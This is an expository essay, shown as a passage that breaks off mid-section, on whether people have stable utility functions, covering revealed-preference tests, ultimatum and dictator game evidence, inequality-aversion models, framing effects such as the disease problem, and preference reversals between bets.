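# Context-Dependence of Human Utility: What Economic Anomalies Show About Stable Preferences

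## What it takes to say that a person has a utility function

In economics, a utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the person it describes always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Economists use these functions to predict what people will buy, how much they will work and how they will respond to a tax. They usually assign each person one fixed function. Over the past fifty years, psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many choices that are hard to reconcile with a fixed function. People choose differently when an experimenter rewords a question, adds an option or renames a game. Many people also give money to strangers they will never meet, and critics of economics often count this as another anomaly.

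A person with a utility function can prefer anything to anything else, such as carrots to cake or a stranger's income to their own. But their ranking has to stay the same from one choice to the next, which is a demanding requirement.

### From a ranking to a number

A utility function represents a preference ranking, which is a set of comparisons between pairs of outcomes. The ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. If the number of outcomes is finite, a utility function that represents the ranking exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

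In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman imagines someone listing outcomes on lined paper, with better outcomes in higher rows and ties in the same row. Completeness gives every outcome a place on the page, and transitivity keeps any outcome from landing in two rows. Numbering the rows, with higher numbers for higher rows, produces a utility function. If a person ranks bread first, then bananas and pineapple together, then carrots, then apples, the numbers could be 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 or 900, 17, 17, 16 and −5, since both sets preserve the ranking.

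A utility function cannot be constructed without transitivity. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers can satisfy. The "money pump" is a practical argument against such cyclic preferences. Suppose a stamp collector has cyclic preferences over three stamps and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps, she can have the stamp she started with and be thirty cents poorer.

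Completeness is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Hausman sees nothing irrational in lacking such a ranking and treats completeness as a limit on where the theory applies. Missing rankings still matter for prediction, because a person who cannot rank two outcomes may still have to choose between them, and something other than a ranking then determines the choice.

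### What the number means

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as pleasure, and of choice as a search for more of it. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to how people rank things. That is still the standard reading. A utility number summarises a pattern of choices or preferences and need not correspond to any feeling. If a person prefers a banana to an apple, the banana gets a higher number because of that preference, not because it contains more utility.

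Since only the order of the utilities matters, most arithmetic on them is meaningless. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but now the second pair has the higher average, 5 against 3.

Representing preferences over gambles requires a richer scale. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive one from preferences over lotteries that meet some further conditions. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. We assign 1 to Cardiff and 0 to Amsterdam. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. This scale carries information about the distances between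 outcomes, but it is still a record of preferences, so two people with identical numbers may differ enormously in how much they enjoy their holidays.

"People maximise utility" means only that people do not rank any available option above the one they chose. It doesn't specify what they want.

### Reading a ranking off choices

Nobody can directly observe how a person ranks their options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring the ranking from what the person chose when other options were available, and economists call the inferred ranking revealed preference.

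The preference we can infer from a person's choice depends on what the person believed. Hausman uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, where Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although he could in fact have eloped with her. An observer who went by the choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet. This is a serious objection to defining preference as choice, which some economists have wanted to do. It is less of an objection to using choices as evidence of preference, provided that one says what the chooser believed.

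An observer can find out that no ranking lies behind a set of choices from an example like this one. A person divides a budget between money for themselves and money for another person. Each bundle lists the person's own money first. At prices (1,2), a dollar for oneself costs 1 and a dollar for the other person costs 2. With an income of 10 at those prices, the person buys (2,4). On another day, with the same income but prices of (2,1), the person buys (4,2).

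| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

Each bundle cost only 8 when the person rejected it, which would have left 2 to spend. The only assumption needed is that the person prefers more money for themselves when the other's amount stays the same. At prices (1,2), the spare 2 would have turned (4,2) into (6,2), but the person chose (2,4), so u(2,4) ≥ u(6,2) > u(4,2). At prices (2,1), the spare 2 would have turned (2,4) into (3,4), but the person chose (4,2), so u(4,2) ≥ u(3,4) > u(2,4). Each bundle would need a higher utility than the other, so no single utility function fits both choices.

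The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this test to any number of purchases. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Choices violate GARP if they contain a chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The example is a chain of two, but longer chains also count, so choices can violate GARP even when no two of them conflict directly.

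Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP. The surprising part, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, is the converse: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous and increasing utility function fits all of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out a proof that runs through a system of inequalities. For each purchase t, with prices p<sub>t</sub> and bundle x<sub>t</sub>, one looks for a number u<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

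u<sub>s</sub> ≤ u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>·(x<sub>s</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>).

The last term is the extra cost, at the prices of purchase t, of buying the other bundle. In the example, this extra cost is 8 − 10 = −2 for both purchases, so the conditions are u<sub>2</sub> ≤ u<sub>1</sub> − 2λ<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>1</sub> ≤ u<sub>2</sub> − 2λ<sub>2</sub>. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When the inequalities have a solution, we can define the utility of a bundle x as the smallest of the quantities u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>·(x − x<sub>t</sub>).

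The test is uninformative without some assumption that people want more of something because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a function that gives every bundle the same number fits any data. Passing the test shows only that some function fits the observed purchases. If those purchases all came from one setting, the person might act on a quite different function in another.

### Keeping the outcomes and changing the context

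The GARP example varies only prices. Most of the anomalies come from experiments that instead keep the material outcomes fixed and change the context. Context means any feature of a choice situation other than the material outcomes of the option chosen, including the wording, the method of asking, the other options, the setting, and the norms in force. If one utility function over material outcomes holds across contexts, choices must satisfy three further conditions.

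Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions, which psychologists call frames, lead to the same choice. A shopper who buys a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" should also buy it when it is labelled "5% fat". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who did most to show that people violate this condition, observed that theorists seldom state it. They explain in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that a model that treats a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities cannot represent how the gamble was described, so anyone who uses the model has already assumed that the description makes no difference.

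Procedure invariance requires that different ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking. Someone who would rather keep their guitar than their bicycle should also ask at least as high a price for the guitar as for the bicycle.

Menu independence requires that the ranking of two options not change when other options are added or removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a dinner guest, Erna, whose host offers her fruit from a basket that has only one apple left. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If the basket also held an orange, she would take the apple. Adding the orange, which she does not want, moves the apple from below "nothing" to above it. Erna is not confused, and it seems odd to call her irrational, which suggests that violations of these conditions can have more than one explanation.

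Complete and transitive preferences need not be stable or independent of context. A person could have a complete and transitive ranking under each wording of a question, but a different one for each wording, and so have as many utility functions as there are wordings. Hausman therefore lists stability and independence of context as extra assumptions, which economists usually leave implicit. He considers independence of context "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

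A single reversal is weak evidence, since a person who is indifferent between two options may pick either. Many experiments also show each participant only one version of a question, so the evidence is a difference between groups. If the experimenter assigned the versions at random, the groups should contain roughly the same mix of rankings. A gap too large to be chance then means that the version changed some people's choices, but it does not show whose.

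### Selfishness is one claim and stability is another

Narrow self-interest is the assumption that a person's utility depends only on their own material payoff. Stability is the assumption that a person has the same utility function across contexts. People confuse the two, perhaps because the textbook consumer satisfies both, but either can be false while the other is true.

Someone who always divides money equally is unselfish and has a stable utility function. At prices (1,2) with an income of 10, a dollar for each person costs 3, so the equal divider buys about 3.33 for each. At prices (2,1) the purchase is the same. A simple function, the smaller of the two payoffs, fits both choices, and it will keep fitting if the person divides equally under every wording and in every setting. The buyer of (2,4) and (4,2) also gave money away both times, but was inconsistent because they bought more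 of whichever dollar had become more expensive. In Andreoni and Miller's *Giving According to GARP* (2002), students chose from budgets of this kind, and nearly all of them made choices that some utility function could fit, including most of those who gave money away.

The opposite case can arise when only a person's own money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once, knowing that both selected gambles would count. One choice was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the participants, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether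 the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles instead, people always chose the better one. The stakes were imaginary, but a smaller version with real money gave the same pattern.

Nobody else's payoff is involved here, so altruism cannot explain the switch. Someone who wanted only money for themselves could still choose this way. In this example, the choice can reasonably be described as an arithmetic mistake by someone who prefers more money, since people recognise the better gamble as soon as they see it. That explanation is harder to defend when neither answer is clearly mistaken.

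Generosity by itself is evidence against narrow self-interest, but we learn almost nothing from it about whether a person's preferences are stable. We learn about stability by seeing whether a person, generous or not, chooses differently when the payoffs have not changed.

### Three answers to test

Of the possible answers to the anomalies, the easiest to refute is that people have stable but unselfish preferences. On this view, economists who assumed narrow self-interest left other people's payoffs out of the utility function, and a single function would fit people's choices if it included them. But if someone's giving changes when the experimenter renames the game without changing any player's payoffs, then no function of payoffs alone can fit that person's choices, however much weight it gives to other people's payoffs.

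Another answer is that preferences are stable and the context changes beliefs or outcomes. Romeo's ranking stayed the same while his beliefs were wrong, and a label may likewise change what a shopper believes is in the pot without changing the shopper's ranking. Erna may have a fixed ranking in which "an apple" and "the last apple, taken from under the host's nose" are different outcomes. Andreoni and Miller allowed for something like this by including in their framework, alongside the two payoffs, a list of features of the game, such as anonymity and framing. They suggested that preferences might be well behaved for any given list and shift systematically as the list changes. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any behaviour fits some utility function, so this answer makes a testable claim only where someone can say in advance, or measure separately, which belief or outcome the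 context has changed.

The remaining answer is that people have no stable preferences, at least for many of the choices economists care about. Some psychologists hold that people construct a preference from the cues in front of them as they choose, rather than consulting a stored ranking. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from their experiments that departures from the standard theory are "too systematic to be dismissed as random error", and that no theory of rational choice can describe how people actually choose. That conclusion is about rational theories in general, and does not by itself establish that people have no stable rankings.

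Each of these answers could be right about a different kind of choice. A person may firmly prefer ten dollars to five, rank apples differently depending on who is watching, and have no ranking of pandas against pyramids.

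## Unselfish choices that still fit a utility function

Economists' best-known evidence against narrow self-interest comes from two games in which many people give up money they could have kept. These people must care about something besides their own payoff. They may still have a fixed ranking, but it must rank combinations of their own payoff and the other player's.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

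In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about their own money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first ultimatum game experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Pairs of players divided 4 or 10 German marks. The average offer was 37%, according to lecture slides by the economist Falk, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When the players repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

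Proposers in later experiments have typically offered 40–50% of the money, as Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. Responders almost always accept such offers but refuse more often as the offer shrinks. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, put the refusal rate in industrial societies at 40–60% for offers below 20%.

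High offers are weak evidence of generosity. A selfish proposer who expects responders to refuse low offers should make a high one, and proposers earn the most by offering about 40% or half, given how often responders refuse. Refusals are much harder to reconcile with selfishness, because the responder gives up money and nobody gains. Güth and Kocher also think refusals are too common to be mistakes. They conclude that the results contradict narrow self-interest but not necessarily rationality in a broader sense.

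The dictator game removes the responder's power to refuse. One person, the dictator, decides how to divide the money, and in the standard version can give money to the recipient but not take any. A selfish dictator would keep everything. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 131 papers, dictators gave away 28.3% on average and 36% of them gave nothing (cited in Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*). Among students, the most common gift is zero and the next most common is half.

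### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

Most players in the early games were students, so it was unclear whether their behaviour was typical of people in general. Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The stake was worth a day or two's wages, and most players did not know who they were playing with. Average offers in these societies ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake, compared with about 44% in industrial societies.

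| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camps) | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

No society's behavior fully matched narrow self-interest. Hadza proposers came closest, offering roughly the amount that earned them the most, but Hadza responders often refused positive offers. The Machiguenga accepted almost every offer, yet their proposers offered more than they needed to.

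Differences in how much people gained from producing things together and how much they relied on markets accounted for 68% of the variation in groups' average offers. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers. Henrich and colleagues suspect that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as low ones, and in their societies accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt. When Orma herders in Kenya played a different game, about contributing to a common pool, they quickly named it after *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for schools and roads, and contributed generously.

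Differences between societies are compatible with stable preferences, because different people can have different utility functions. The analogies players draw between the game and everyday life are harder to reconcile with stable preferences. If an Orma player contributes because the game resembles *harambee*, the same player might keep the money in a game with identical payoffs that resembled something else. Henrich and colleagues used the same protocol everywhere, so they could not test this.

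### A utility function that includes inequality

The most widely used attempt to write such preferences down comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players, their function is

U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0),

where "own" and "other" are the two payoffs. The number α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. A selfish person has α = β = 0. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is less than 1 and no greater than α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

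Take a responder who must decide whether to accept a share s of one unit of money, where s is less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − s, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting therefore has utility s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both players with nothing and has utility 0. The responder refuses when

s − α(1 − 2s) < 0, which rearranges to s < α/(1 + 2α).

The responder accepts every positive offer when α = 0 and rejects any offer below a third of the total when α = 1. As α grows, the threshold approaches one half but never reaches it.

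For a dictator who gives away a share g, up to half, the utility is

(1 − g) − β(1 − 2g) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)g.

This is a straight line in g. If β is greater than 1/2, the line slopes upwards and the dictator gives until the two payoffs are equal, because giving more would cost money and leave the dictator with less than the recipient. If β is less than 1/2, the line slopes downwards and the dictator gives nothing.

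The same fixed preferences can produce fair outcomes in one setting and harsh ones in another. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when two people bargain alone. A seller whose sense of fairness keeps them from undercutting rivals may lose the sale without making payoffs more equal, so even someone with a high β may act like a selfish person.

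The function fails in some cases. It predicts that dictators will give half or nothing, but many people give something in between. Every Tsimane dictator gave something, and their most common gift was 25%. Among the Hadza, the most common gift was 10%. Only a dictator with β of exactly 1/2 could choose such amounts, and that dictator would be indifferent between all gifts from zero to half. The function also can't explain why the Au and Gnau refused offers above half. To refuse 60%, a responder would need a β greater than 3, and anyone with β above 1 would destroy some of their own money to reduce their lead.

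Curved utility functions can easily fit the in-between gifts, which are a problem for linear ones. For example, someone whose utility is 3·ln(own) + ln(other), where ln is the natural logarithm, will always give away exactly a quarter. The refusals of generous offers are harder to fit because those players seem to have disliked a future obligation, which does not appear in the payoffs.

### What the stakes change

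Fehr and Schmidt's threshold for refusing an offer is a share of the money, so a responder who refuses 10% of $10 should also refuse 10% of $10,000. That sounds implausible, and critics have long suspected that people act fairly only when it costs them little money.

Larney and colleagues pooled 31 studies, with 3,233 participants, that varied the sum at stake. In the ultimatum game, raising the stakes changed the share that proposers offered by only 0.02 standard deviations, or almost nothing. In the dictator game, the share given away fell by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect that grew with the gap between low and high stakes. Offers may hold up better than gifts because proposers who fear a refusal have more to lose when the stakes are high.

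Most of those studies used modest sums. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues varied the stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410) in villages in north-east India. They encouraged proposers to make low offers so that there would be enough of them to study refusals. Responders were less likely to refuse a given percentage when the stakes were high. At the highest stakes, about a year's income, they refused only one of 24 offers, according to the summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). At the next-highest, about a month's income, they still refused more than a quarter.

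This result counts against Fehr and Schmidt's formula but not against utility functions in general. If accepting an insulting offer feels as bad to a responder as losing $20, whatever the stakes, the responder will refuse $1 out of $10 but accept $1,000 out of $10,000, and both choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.

Some researchers save money by asking participants to imagine the stakes. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) randomly assigned 1,195 people in an online experiment to real money, a one-in-ten chance of real money, or hypothetical money. When the sum was £1, average gifts were around 42% in all three groups, though hypothetical gifts clustered more tightly around half. When 308 new participants divided £5, they gave 31.4% if the money was real, 41.1% if it was hypothetical, and 42.4% if they had a one-in-ten chance of payment.

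Many participants may not have understood that the money was imaginary. In a further experiment with 299 people, fewer than 30% of those who read that payments were "hypothetical" were sure that no real money was involved, compared with about 70% of those who read that the money "is not real". People who mistake a hypothetical game for a real one will make the two look more alike than they are. The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), gives this as a possible reason why experimenters have found such small differences.

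A person who gives more when the money is imaginary is not being inconsistent, because only a real gift costs anything. The result matters more for how far to trust experiments that don't use real money. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) points out that even where real and hypothetical money produce the same average, changing something else in the experiment may have a different effect with each. The dictator gifts at £5 suggest that hypothetical games exaggerate generosity, but not that it disappears when the money is real.

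### Andreoni and Miller's test

Fitting a utility function to one gift proves very little, because some function fits any single choice. Andreoni and Miller had 176 economics students make a series of dictator choices at varying prices of giving, and checked each student's choices against GARP, the revealed-preference test.

Each student divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. A token could be worth more to one than to the other. If it was worth three points to the holder and one to the recipient, the holder gave up three points for every point the recipient gained, so the price of giving was 3. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

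| Tokens | Points per token kept | Points per token passed | Price of giving | Average tokens passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 14.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 19.4 |
| 75 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 22.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14.6 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 23.0 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12.7 |
| 75 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |

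In four sessions, 142 students faced eight of these budgets, and in a fifth, 34 students faced all eleven. When the price was 1, as in an ordinary dictator game, students gave away 23% on average. Much like purchases, giving fell as the price rose, from 37% of students' tokens at the lowest price to under 9% at the highest.

Andreoni and Miller report that, allowing for small errors, over 98% of the students made choices consistent with maximising a utility function. Eighteen of the 176 students, about 10%, broke at least one revealed-preference axiom, but for 14 of them an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed every violation. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious the remaining violations were by how much a person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Only three students needed a cut of more than 5%, and the largest cut needed was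 17%.

Andreoni and Miller checked whether the test was too easy by simulating 50,000 people who chose at random. On the eight budgets, 78.1% of the simulated people violated the axioms, compared with 13 of the 142 real students (9%). On the eleven budgets, the figures were 94.7% and 5 of 34 (15%). Selfish students could still have inflated the pass rate, because someone who keeps everything every time passes automatically. A second simulation therefore drew each choice from those the students had actually made on that budget. Violations were still common, at 76.4% and 85.7%, so the high pass rate came from the consistency of each student's own choices.

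They also did well compared with people choosing ordinary consumer goods. In Aurelio Mattei's experiment with eight consumer goods and twenty budgets, which Andreoni and Miller cite for comparison, 30–50% of participants violated GARP. This makes it hard to single out generosity as irrational. It doesn't show that people are more consistent about charity than about shopping, because having more goods and budgets gave Mattei's participants more chances to violate GARP.

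The students were consistent in quite different ways. Forty of them (22.7%) always kept everything. Another 25 (14.2%) always made the two payoffs equal. Eleven (6.2%) gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them, as someone would who wanted the largest total. The other 57% fell near one of these patterns without matching it exactly. Andreoni and Miller described them with the function

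U = (a·own<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)·other<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where a is the weight on one's own payoff and ρ governs how readily a person trades one payoff for the other as the price changes. When ρ is near 1, the person chases whichever payoff is cheaper. When it is far below zero, they insist on keeping the payoffs in proportion. The nearly selfish students had an estimated a of 0.76 and ρ of 0.62, while for those close to equal division the estimates were 0.65 and −0.35.

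Andreoni and Miller estimated these functions in a classroom, but the functions also had some success predicting behavior elsewhere. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players in their earlier experiment on this game cooperated 20% of the time, and the estimated functions implied a rate between 6% and 22%. That range is wide, but pure selfishness would imply no cooperation.

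### What the test held fixed

All of these students made their choices anonymously in a classroom, under much the same instructions. Only the number and value of the tokens changed. Andreoni and Miller knew that a student might choose differently elsewhere. When they compared their predictions with other dictator experiments, they left out two prominent studies because their "double-blind" procedure seemed to change the situation too much. Under that procedure, even the experimenter doesn't know who gave what. Gifts in those studies averaged 9.2% and 15%.

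Some of their own data are hard to explain with a utility function that depends only on payoffs. The 34 students in the fifth session faced some divisions that they could not alter, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person. They could choose only how much each token was worth, from zero to ten cents. At ten cents, the student got $1 and the other person $13, while at zero both got nothing. Someone with Fehr and Schmidt's function and α = 1, who refuses offers below a third, should choose zero here, because the student's share is only 7%. Only seven students lowered the value at all, and only one of them lowered it to zero. In ultimatum games, by contrast, responders refuse about half of all low offers. The comparison is rough, because those responders were different people and the students could make partial cuts. But the most likely explanation for the difference is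 that nobody had chosen to treat the students unfairly. If so, people care about how a division came about as well as the division itself.

In *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) ran a more direct test by varying how much money the recipient started with. Suppose a dictator with $10 gives $5 to a recipient who has nothing. If the experimenter first moves $1 from the dictator to the recipient, a dictator who cares only about final payoffs should give $4, which again leaves each of them with $5. In an earlier experiment, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok moved $3 in this way, and the average gift fell by only 86 cents.

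Korenok and colleagues gave 119 dictators 18 budgets each, with varying starting amounts and prices. A function of the two final payoffs could fit the choices of only 40% of them. Adding the size of the gift as a third variable, on the theory that people enjoy giving, raised this to 66%. Most of the rest were close, and only 13% of all the dictators had contradictions that would have taken a budget cut of more than 5% to remove. So a utility function can still fit people's choices when starting amounts change, but often only if it includes something besides the final payoffs. Other economists have similarly added a term for following a social norm.

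The way an experimenter assigns roles may also affect giving. Andreoni and Miller had every student act as both a dictator and a recipient, whereas in the standard game half the participants only receive. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, corrected hundreds of errors in Engel's data and recorded which arrangement each experiment had used. When everyone both gave and received, people gave less on average, and their giving depended more on how much each gift was worth to the recipient.

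Korenok and colleagues used both arrangements and found no statistically significant difference between them on any single budget. But their averages differ in the direction Grech and colleagues would expect. Dictators who were also recipients gave more on all six budgets where the price of giving was a third or less, and less on all six where it was 3 or more. Payoffs may explain some of this, since a dictator who expects a gift from someone else does not know their own final payoff when choosing.

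## Choices that change with wording, method of asking and starting point

The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment chose consistently when prices changed and the instructions stayed the same. Other experimenters have kept the options the same and changed the wording, the method of asking, or what participants start with. Unselfishness cannot explain the results of these experiments, because in nearly all of them only the chooser stands to gain or lose.

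### The disease problem

The most famous of these experiments is a partial exception because it concerns other people's lives, though the lives are imaginary and the same number are at risk in both versions of the question. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Another 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 would.

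If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same two options. In the first group 72% chose the sure option, and in the second only 22% did. This violates description invariance. A utility function that depends on the number of survivors can favour either option, but it has to favour the same one under both descriptions.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with a reference point, the level against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. Someone who reads about people being saved starts from 600 deaths and counts survivors as gains. Someone who reads about people dying starts from zero deaths and counts the dead as losses. In their model, prospect theory, each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives, and the value of a loss is the same with a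 minus sign. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3. The sure option is therefore better when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble is better when they are described as deaths.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small probabilities and understate moderate and large ones. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which one participant in ten played for real money, shows how wording can interact with these weights. When participants chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 42% preferred the $30 bet. Another group faced a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. They had to choose in advance between a certain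 $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if the game continued. The overall chances of winning were again 25% and 20%, but this time 74% chose the $30. They seem to have treated the $30 as certain, although they had only a 25% chance of getting it.

The disease problem replicates well, usually with a smaller effect than the original. Klein and colleagues (2014) reran it and twelve other effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. The disease problem's effect was between 53% and 67% of its original size, according to Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*. Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to weaken the effect much. About a quarter of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in *Online panels in social science research* had seen it before, and they showed about the same effect as everyone else.

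Gaines reports one clear failure to replicate, in which 1,000 Americans answered a version about relaxing COVID restrictions in autumn 2020 and their choices differed by only about 5 percentage points between the two wordings. But Gaines had also changed the text so that people in the gain version read that the sure option would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that 400 would die. Most of the other pandemic replications found effects at least as large as Klein and colleagues had.

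Readers of the standard wording learn what happens to 200 people in one version and to 400 in the other, and have to work out the rest. David Mandel suggested that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the two versions describe different outcomes, and it is sensible to answer them differently. Mandel found a smaller gap when he added the word "exactly", but he had only about 38 people in each group. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 per group and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had found the effect in class every year with "exactly" in the text.

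Describing the outcomes in full makes more difference. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults four such problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some participants read complete descriptions, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". The complete descriptions removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it. Earlier researchers had mostly found that complete descriptions eliminated the effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants.

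| Experiment | Chose sure option, gain wording | Chose sure option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 74% | 41% |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% |
| DeKay, usual wording | 76% | 52% |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75% | 65% |

Each person in these experiments saw only one wording, so we can't tell how many people would contradict themselves. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people answered both versions. The share choosing the sure option was 71% with the gain wording and 55% with the loss wording, and about 20% of people individually showed the framing effect. After seeing the two versions side by side, those people rated answering them differently as somewhat reasonable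 (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3), whereas Kahneman and Tversky had believed that such people wish they had been consistent. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, illustrate preference reversals with someone who says he prefers the coffee at Joe's but will pay more for a cup at Bob's. Psychologists first produced these reversals with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets and later price each bet separately. Each pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest prize, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a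 bigger one. People often chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the P bet.

One male student saw the following pair several times, and Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed him about it afterwards.

| | Win | Lose | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35/36 chance of 400 points | 1/36 chance of 100 points | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
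| $ bet | 11/36 chance of 1,600 points | 25/36 chance of 150 points | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

He chose the P bet all three times, which implies u(P) > u($). But if his bids show what the bets were worth to him, he valued the $ bet at 500 points or more and the P bet at 400, which implies u($) > u(P). Someone trading with him at those values could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points.

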